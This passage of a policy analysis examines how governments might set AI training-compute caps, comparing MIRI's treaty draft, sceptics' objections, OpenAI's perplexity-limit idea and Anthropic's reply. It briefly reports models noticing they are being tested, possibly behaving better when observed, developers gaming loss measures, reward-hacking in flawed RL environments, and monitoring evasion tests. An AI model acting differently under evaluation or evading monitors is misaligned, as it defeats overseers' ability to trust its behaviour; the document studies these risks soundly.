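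Negotiators couldn't derive a cap from a gap that wide, but it does suit a quantity near the bottom of the IPCC's ladder, where a panel can't honestly give a likelihood. Lohn advises policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the outcome will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. When the outcome is that dangerous capabilities begin at a given amount of compute, the evidence against will usually be weaker, because a test that finds no dangerous capability rules out so little.

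## The case for setting a cap without an agreed estimate

If scientists mostly don't know where danger begins, governments could stop asking them for a number and set the cap some other way. Two groups of researchers recommend roughly this, for opposite reasons. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban large training runs now because nobody knows how close the danger is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think guesses about AI catastrophe are too weak a basis for such a ban.

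### A cap below today's largest models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's team drafted the agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, show inspectors the code and data, and wait for written approval. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models of any size but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to them.

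This is a low limit. It would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and was somewhat behind the frontier when the team wrote. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars.

Developers do have one well-tested forecasting tool, scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to small training runs, that predict how a model's loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen) will fall as compute grows. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from November 2025, explains why these formulas can't locate where danger begins. Loss alone doesn't show what a model can do, so a forecaster has to connect it to something like a test score, and then show that the test reflects what people could do with the model. A formula might correctly predict a slightly lower loss at 10^26 FLOP without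 showing whether the model could help a novice grow a virus. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly.

The team concludes that the cap should be conservative. It compares the world to a driver in fog who should brake hard because he knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is. The comparison assumes that the cliff exists, which sceptics dispute, and gives no reason to stop at 10^24 FLOP rather than 10^22. A better argument for 10^24 is that developers have already passed it without building a superintelligence. By the team's count, between 50 and 100 models had used more than that by mid-2025. A cap at 10^24 would return developers to a scale they have already exceeded, leaving some margin in case better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

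MIRI still calls the choice a gamble. The world would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods that existed before the agreement, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods that researchers develop illegally afterwards. Developing those methods would be illegal because the draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.

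Convenience partly explains the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. The same cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

### Who would move the cap

A guessed threshold is easier to accept if someone can correct it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a new technical body would propose changes to an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. If delay posed a security risk, the head could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Either country could veto that approval, so if the head lowered the 10^24 threshold because tests suggested it was too high, either one could restore it after thirty days.

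According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the technical body could test new models to update the thresholds, and a conference would review the agreement every three years. The body might share summaries of its results but would keep the details secret by default. In practice, it would be making its own estimate of where dangerous capabilities begin, and most governments could not check it.

MIRI's proposals have varied more in procedure than in numbers. An earlier treaty text appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its *Article IV* sets the same thresholds as the later draft, but it lets a declared run go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, and it lets two-thirds of the council authorise exceptions to the ban. The later draft requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each declared run,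 and it lets either country veto an exception.

Miotti (2023) had already proposed the figure of 10^24 two years earlier, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while working at the AI company Conjecture.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Lighter controls | Regulation from 10^21 FLOP | Monitoring and prior approval from 10^22 FLOP |
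| Existing models above the cap | Banned, including possession and use | Still allowed, with limits on further training |
| Who changes the thresholds | A yearly conference of all parties, and later an international agency | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

Read literally, Miotti's treaty would have outlawed GPT-4. Its summary also states more openly that the thresholds are expected to come down as methods improve. The agency could lift the ban only on compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

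Neither text derives 10^24 from a calculation, and Scher and colleagues ask readers to treat their numbers as guesses. The match between the two figures also suggests that they are not estimates of where danger begins. MIRI's team cites a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could do what took about 9 × 10^24 in 2023. If Miotti's figure had been an estimate of where danger begins, the equivalent two years later would have been close to 10^23.

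### Why sceptics distrust the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government should not restrict its citizens' freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government justifies a restriction with a probability, the forecaster must be able to explain where the probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three kinds of explanation, and they think all three fail for AI catastrophe.

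An inductive estimate relies on the record of similar events, as when an insurer prices a policy from the accidents of similar drivers. To estimate the risk of human extinction through AI, forecasters have looked for such a record in the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution. But neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

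A deductive estimate relies on a trustworthy model of how the event comes about. Astronomers have such a model for asteroid impacts. They can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a failed deductive estimate in AI closely resembles an onset estimate. Several studies have predicted the compute needed for human-level AI by assuming that it would take about as many operations as a human brain, then assuming a figure for the brain. An error in either assumption carries over into the prediction.

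That leaves estimates based on forecasters' judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, but a quarter of them put it above 12 per cent and a quarter below 0.25 per cent. The forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

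Track records may not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never reports a probability below 1 per cent. Under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell from the scores which forecaster was better. If the lowest probability that forecaster will report is ε, the average difference in score is roughly ε², while luck gives the scores a variance of about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed therefore grows as 1/ε⁴.

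This calculation assumes that the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck affects both scores alike and the number of forecasts needed drops to around a hundred thousand, which is still far more than any panel will make. A panel that had correctly predicted several generations of models would have shown skill near the middle of its estimate, but its record would hardly help anyone decide whether its 5 per cent figure should have been 0.5 per cent.

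Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

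Much of this argument concerns extinction, which is harder to forecast than danger-onset compute. One reader commented on the essay that the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, and that nobody can define a baseline in which they do nothing. Danger-onset compute avoids this problem because it depends on the methods available at a stated date, whatever governments do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestone is unambiguous and relevant to the real world. A controlled trial in which beginners attempt laboratory work with a model's help would meet that condition much better than an exam score. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to small probabilities still applies in full, because a cap depends on such probabilities.

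### From bad probabilities to resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor develop an alternative. They expect disagreement about AI risk to last because it comes from different views of the world that evidence is unlikely to reconcile. They recommend policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Most of these policies are meant to build resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks, and include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, and compulsory incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because it concentrates power and leaves a single point of failure.

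*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal government. A compute cap acts on anticipated harm and, where the worry is misuse, also burdens people who would not cause it. A cap set by a treaty that legislatures had debated and ratified would arguably not bypass normal government.

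Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that a cap would hold. Nuclear controls work partly because weapons need enriched uranium, and they see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. MIRI thinks advanced chips are one, since Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo a system that relies on restrictions alone. MIRI's team shares this fear, which is why its draft restricts research too.

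Critics have objected that the sceptics are more confident than their argument justifies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the first essay that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the sceptics are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035. But it describes biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic danger, and says some of the sceptics' predictions about AI's limits in forecasting and persuasion are already wrong or soon will be.

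### The estimate inside each position

Both camps decline to give a number, but their recommendations depend on one. F(c) is the probability that c FLOP is enough for the dangerous capability. If a government will accept at most a probability r of permitting a dangerous model, and it agrees to a cap of c FLOP, it has to believe that F(c) is no greater than r.

Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and they expect a superintelligence built with present methods to be fatal. They can therefore consistently support a cap of 10^24 only if they think the chance that this much compute is enough for superintelligence is well below 10 per cent. They write that the cap is below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with current algorithms. An estimate of where danger begins would fall in the IPCC's category A, for quantities too poorly understood even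 to be given a confidence level, but the proposal relies only on a much firmer judgement that danger is unlikely to begin below the cap.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested whether spending more computing time on each answer could make up for a smaller training run. On a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP matched the score of models trained with ten times as much, but needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,000. The gains levelled off as the token budget grew. Users can therefore make a model trained at the cap perform like one trained with somewhat more compute, though apparently only up to a point.

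A government that sets no cap is also making a judgement. It accepts whatever F(c) turns out to be at the largest size developers can afford, unless it thinks that a cap would fail or that resilience could contain the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. A government can decline to legislate without declaring AI safe, just as a jury can acquit without declaring the defendant innocent. This is a fair defence of the government's legitimacy, but it does not change the odds, and the people who live with the outcome might reasonably ask what the government thought the odds were.

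A cap of 10^24 FLOP could reflect a belief that larger models are very dangerous or just a low tolerance for risk, so an observer can't infer the estimate behind it.

### Rules that hold across many estimates

A defender of either position can reply that a rule need not rest on any single estimate if it works under all the plausible ones. Suppose three groups of experts put the median onset of the hypothetical pathogen capability at 10^25.5, 10^26.5 and 10^28 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 in the exponent. The table gives the probability that each cap would still allow the dangerous model.

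| Cap | Median 10^25.5 | Median 10^26.5 | Median 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 37% | 16% | 2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 63% | 37% | 9% |

A government willing to accept a 20 per cent chance could adopt a cap of 10^24 without deciding which group was right, because that cap would meet its limit under all three estimates. To adopt 10^26, it would have to side with the most relaxed group. The reply is therefore sound but limited. It also makes the evidence much easier to provide, because scientists would only have to agree on which estimates are plausible, not on a single estimate.

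They would still have to agree on that much. If a fourth group put the median at 10^24.5, the probability that dangerous capabilities begin below a cap of 10^24 would be 37 per cent, and the rule would fail. Excluding that group would be a judgement about the lower tail.

The table also leaves out the downside of a cap. A cap of 10^24 guards against underestimating the danger, but if the most relaxed group is right, it forbids a great many useful and harmless models. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies have the opposite weakness. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that encouraging the open release of models, for example, might make a superintelligence harder to control.

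Some measures are worth taking whether the danger is close or remote. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. MIRI proposes to build up to its ban in stages, beginning with domestic chip tracking and some information sharing, after which the United States and China would give each other advance notice of major training runs. These steps impose a fairly small burden if the danger is remote and would help a great deal if it is close. A duty to report runs could therefore start without an onset estimate. The same argument does not support a ban, which would impose a heavy burden if the danger is far off.

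### What waiting would cost

The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report both warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which good evidence may come too late to act on. Waiting would also make a cap harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments would also have to control who runs the model, which would require more invasive inspections. Meanwhile, chips would spread to more places, perhaps including secret state facilities, and as methods improved, smaller clusters would become worth hiding. On the trend the team cites, inspectors who now need to watch clusters of 16 chips would need to watch clusters of about five after one year and two after two years.

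A more serious drawback of waiting is that a developer may cross the line in the meantime. Under the middle estimate in the table, if the largest training run grows from 10^26 to 10^26.5 FLOP while a panel works, the probability that it is enough for the dangerous capability rises from 37 to 50 per cent, even if methods don't improve. Under the most relaxed estimate, it rises only from 9 to 16 per cent. A government therefore needs a rough onset estimate to judge whether it has time to wait for the panel's.

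Acting early has drawbacks too. MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". Such a mistake might last, because under the draft either the United States or China could block an increase. The cap would also stop developers from training the larger models whose test results could show that it was too strict.

Even so, a cap might make the estimate easier to produce. The team at MIRI suggests that if a halt did stop progress in algorithms and data, scaling laws might support some solid predictions, because methods would stay fixed, as the formulas assume. Inspectors would see a steady supply of declared runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, all using approved techniques, and the technical body could test the resulting models. Those are close to the conditions researchers would need to measure how a dangerous capability grows with compute. They would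 still have to extrapolate beyond 10^24, and other scientists could check the work only if the technical body published more than the draft requires. A cap adopted on these grounds should expire unless the parties renew it, since otherwise a single veto could keep the original guess in force long after better evidence arrived.

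## The case for measuring something other than training compute

MIRI and lawmakers both chose training compute as their scale, and an onset range in the IPCC's style would use it too. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that laws on frontier AI largely assume that more pretraining leads to more advanced capabilities. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo saw growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, but compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In late 2026, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in public about what to measure instead.

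### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, which is zero for a certain and correct guess and large for a bad surprise. The pretraining loss is the average over T tokens that the model has not seen before:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

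perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens, and its loss is 1.39. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the "perplexity scores" of about 0.8 in news reports are really losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats prediction and compression as the same skill. A token that a model expects with probability p takes −log2 p bits to store, so a better predictor can compress the same text into a smaller file.

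Loss has a big advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in training methods. Two training runs of 10^26 FLOP count the same under a compute cap, even if one uses methods three years newer, but the newer run will usually reach a lower loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, who thinks perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

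### OpenAI's proposal

In an essay published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. As a first step, he released OpenAI's own figures, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

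*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports several reasons for measuring loss. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't top out as ordinary benchmarks do. It can also give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before the riskier later stages of training.

Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, stated the idea as a principle. They wrote that labs should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that passing each limit should require proof of adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where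 the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

A panel that switched from compute to loss would still have the hard part left, which is finding the point where danger begins, and it would start with less public data. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The first threshold in OpenAI's statement also depends on whether people can still monitor what models do, so it could move even if the models stayed the same. An estimate of where a named capability begins would therefore give negotiators only part of what they needed to set that threshold.

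### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and welcoming the idea of shared measures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most damaging objection to using loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and training reinforces whatever worked. The figures below, which 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts, show how much loss leaves out. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

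| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the Claude losses can't be compared with the OpenAI ones.)

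From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A loss limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its capabilities but no maximum. A cap needs a maximum, because it has to guarantee that permitted models are not too capable.

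Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of how large the gap is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast ECI scores rise among reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity. These scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading labs, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly once a cap leaves labs no other way to improve.

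Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. Under a cap based on loss, a developer wants its model's loss to look higher than the model's abilities warrant. 机器之心 lists some of his examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the test text differ in format from the training data. None of these has to weaken the finished model, and they cost almost nothing because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower a capability score, by contrast, a company must make its product worse or lie about it.

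*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but they would have more trouble with a company that had switched to a new training objective for what might be good reasons.

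Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. If a practice task rewards bad behaviour, heavy optimisation makes that behaviour worse. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Phoenix, reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for these tasks and that flawed ones helped to cause some recent incidents.

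The direct evidence for this is thin. In an automated audit of four models from the same generation, the misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at noticing it was being tested, which could account for some of its good behaviour. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, which Kaplan acknowledges, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning and so leaves monitors less to read.

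The objection matters for an onset estimate even if Kaplan is wrong about the safety of RL. A panel would estimate the dangerous level of loss from models whose developers could divide their effort between pretraining and RL as they liked. Once a limit on loss applied, developers would put more effort into RL, and models would become dangerous at a higher loss than the panel had estimated. A compute cap similarly leads developers to put more effort into efficiency research.

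Kaplan would replace a single limit with four measures: loss, kept as an early warning; a capability score taken after all training is finished; tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators embedded in the labs would check the figures on unreleased models. A panel could usefully report on all of this, but a treaty that set a limit for each measure would need several onset estimates, and nobody can yet supply even one.

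### Most Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan's post also discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Outsiders had tended to overestimate these figures. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has confirmed that the total includes reinforcement learning.

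The statement covers only "most" of Anthropic's released models, and Anthropic has not listed which ones. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion who makes his own estimates of training runs, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He thinks the models below that threshold include Opus versions up to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. Outsiders can therefore conclude that some model near the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP, but not that Anthropic's best model did.

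Even this narrower reading is awkward for an outside panel, which would have to compare what each model can do with how much compute it took. Nesov's earlier guess for the Opus 4 series was 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the true figure was below 10^26, the guess was at least three times too high, an error of at least 0.48 in the exponent. Averaging over many models doesn't remove this kind of error when most of the guesses are wrong in the same direction. Overestimates are also dangerous, because a panel that overestimates the compute behind today's models will place the onset of dangerous capabilities too high and make a lax cap look safe.

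The effect on a range centred near or above 10^26 FLOP depends on what models trained with less compute can do. The invented estimate for the pathogen capability, with a median of 10^26.5 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the exponent, gave a 37 per cent chance that 10^26 is enough. If a proper trial showed that one of the models trained with less than 10^26 already had the capability, the panel would have to rule out every threshold above 10^26 and rescale the remaining probabilities to total 100 per cent. The median would drop to about 10^25.1. The chance that 10^25 is enough would rise from 16 to 43 per cent, and the chance for 10^24 from 5 to 13 per cent.

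No published trial has shown that AI models give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, but several developers have been unable to rule this out for their own models. A panel that had assumed those models took several times 10^26 FLOP to train should at least lower its range.

机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments and synthetic training data use so much of it. Most of that compute is not counted in the total for a single run. A group with 10^26 FLOP and nothing else might therefore fail to reproduce a model that Anthropic trained with less, unless the methods and data had leaked. Anyone producing an onset estimate would need to state whether they assume such a leak.

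Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for legal duties to start at a lower compute threshold, 10^25.

### How an onset estimate ages

Better methods would make a compute estimate go out of date even if every figure in it were right. If methods improve g-fold a year, the onset falls by log10(g) in the exponent each year:

log10 C(t years later) = log10 C(now) − t × log10(g)

At a threefold annual improvement, the rate MIRI's team cites, the onset falls by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. At sixfold it falls by 0.78, so an onset of 10^26 FLOP drops to about 10^23.7 after three years. The next table applies both rates to the invented estimate and shows how the risk changes under a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP.

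| Years since the estimate | Median onset at threefold | Chance that 10^24 is enough | Median onset at sixfold | Chance that 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26.5 | 5% | 10^26.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 10^26.0 | 9% | 10^25.7 | 13% |
| 3 | 10^25.1 | 24% | 10^24.2 | 46% |
| 6 | 10^23.6 | 60% | 10^21.8 | 93% |

The last row covers about one IPCC cycle. A constant rate can't be trusted for that long, but at any plausible rate the estimate would be useless well before the next report. The AI panels report about once a year, so an estimate from one of them would be too high by roughly half to three-quarters of an order of magnitude by the time its replacement came out. That error is tolerable for a range three orders of magnitude wide, but less so for a cap carefully set in the range's lower tail. If a panel stops taking in new evidence six months before it publishes, its estimate is already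 0.24 to 0.39 orders of magnitude too high on the day it appears.

A panel could publish the rate of decline along with the estimate and let readers do the subtraction, but the rate is also uncertain. The difference between a threefold and a sixfold annual decline amounts to 0.3 orders of magnitude after one year and 0.9 after three. Progress can also come in jumps. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 by themselves cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, so a model that had needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP would now need 10^26.

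The overestimates of compute also distort estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose outsiders compare an old model with an equally capable one from two years later and conclude that the compute has fallen ninefold, or threefold a year. If they have overestimated the new model's compute by a factor of three, the true fall was 27-fold, or about 5.2-fold a year. They would therefore put the onset of dangerous capabilities at too high a level of compute and expect that level to fall too slowly.

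An onset expressed as a loss goes out of date more slowly than one expressed as training compute, because loss already reflects better pretraining methods. But Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later stages. An onset expressed as a loss in 2023 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2025. Loss can also improve faster than capability. 机器之心 cites a METR analysis that found OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in capability scores.

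### What still favours compute

The best argument for compute is still that developers choose the amount in advance, so an inspector can refuse permission before a run starts. Developers can forecast loss from smaller runs, but an inspector would have to trust the forecast.

Kaplan's disclosure weakens the other argument for compute, that outsiders can check it against chips and electricity, less than it seems to. The estimates that proved too high came from people working from public clues such as prices, whereas treaty inspectors would have access to the data centres and their records. Inspectors would still need some help from the developer. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an inspector who knew how long the chips had run, but not which kind of number they used, could be wrong by that factor.

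Loss is much harder to check from outside. Results depend on the test text and on how each company splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of held-out data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would correct for the differences in tokenization. Someone would still have to run the test on the real model, inside a company that might prefer to keep its results private during a negotiation.

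The two kinds of limit also fail differently. Under a fixed compute cap, developers would use each new method at once, and the permitted models would grow steadily more capable. Under a perplexity cap, developers would keep discovering methods they weren't allowed to use fully. Larsen and colleagues worry that a thief, or a company that broke the agreement, could use these methods to catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would prefer it to come with limits on research into pretraining methods. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a perplexity cap would come too late to prevent one.

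Monitoring compute can miss secret projects. backslashN points out that some plans for an international slowdown assume any cluster large enough to matter will be observed, and that this assumption weakens as frontier models need less compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which is what negotiators are supposed to learn from an onset estimate.

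### Estimating danger in capability and converting it to compute

A panel could estimate the capability level at which danger begins, then publish a separate, dated estimate of the training compute needed to reach that level. Similarly, governments set a climate goal in degrees of warming, and the IPCC estimates how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit and still meet it.

As an invented example, suppose the panel thinks a model can guide a novice through producing the pathogen once it scores about 185 on some capability scale, with a standard deviation of 8. The conversion for December 2026 says that the most efficient developer needs 10^26 FLOP to reach 180, and that every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points:

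log10 C = 26 + (danger score − 180) / 10

The median onset is then 10^26.5 FLOP. Uncertainty about the score alone gives the exponent a standard deviation of 0.8. If converting the score to compute adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6, the combined standard deviation is 1.0, and the chance that 10^25 FLOP is enough for dangerous capabilities is about 7 per cent.

If methods improve sixfold over a year, the danger score stays at 185, but the conversion falls by 0.78 and the risk at 10^25 rises to 24 per cent. To keep the risk at 7 per cent, the treaty would have to lower its cap to about 10^24.2. A small technical team could update the conversion every few months, while the full panel would revisit the danger score only when new trials came in. The treaty would still cap a quantity that inspectors can calculate in advance, and the rule for lowering the cap would be set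 before anyone knew whom the next reduction would hurt.

The separation would also show negotiators which parts of the estimate are uncertain. Developers could improve the conversion greatly just by disclosing the compute used to train models that evaluators have already scored, but only trials with real people would improve the danger score. On the IPCC's scale, the evidence might support a range for the conversion while still supporting only a direction of change for the danger score.

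Choosing a capability scale is a serious difficulty. A general index like the ECI is poorly suited to measuring how far apart models are. The essay *General capability* compares it to IQ, where the size of a step depends on modelling assumptions, so ten points near the top need not mean the same as ten points lower down. The scores are also imprecise: Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly seven points wide, about the same as the gap on Anthropic's version of the index between Fable 5.2 and the much stronger internal model of November 2026.

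A general score may also fail to measure the relevant danger, since a model could be excellent at mathematics but useless in a laboratory. For the pathogen capability, a better scale would be based on the task itself, such as the share of beginners who complete a harmless version of the work with a model's help. Such trials are slow and expensive, so the panel would have few data points and might have to use the general index to fill the gaps between them.

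Converting capability scores to training compute will also put the danger onset too high if the conversion is fitted to public data. Danger-onset compute is a minimum, so it depends on the most efficient developer in the world, who has good commercial reasons not to publish. Public data will describe less efficient developers. Embedded evaluators could correct this bias if their agreements allowed them to report training compute alongside capability scores. Until they can, the panel should treat its converted figure as an upper estimate and state how much less compute the best private methods might plausibly need.

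## Whether consensus reports understate unlikely but grave outcomes

Negotiators would take a compute cap from the lower tail of a panel's estimate of where danger begins, whether the panel estimates that compute level directly or converts it from a capability score. Experts have the least evidence about this tail, and critics of the IPCC argue that scientists are also most likely to play it down when they have to agree on a text. The IPCC has published ranges since 1990, so this claim can be checked against its record.

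### Forty years of one climate range

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. Like danger-onset compute, it is a single unknown number with large consequences for policy, but its dangerous values are the high ones.

The American meteorologist Jule Charney chaired the committee that produced the first influential estimate, in 1979. The committee relied on two groups of climate modellers, whose figures were about 2°C and about 4°C. Charney thought half a degree was a reasonable margin of error, so he subtracted it from the lower figure and added it to the higher one. The resulting range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C lasted, with one interruption, until 2021.

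| Report | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney committee, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| First to Third Assessments, 1990–2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C in the first two |
| Fourth Assessment, 2007 | 2–4.5°C (likely) | 3°C |
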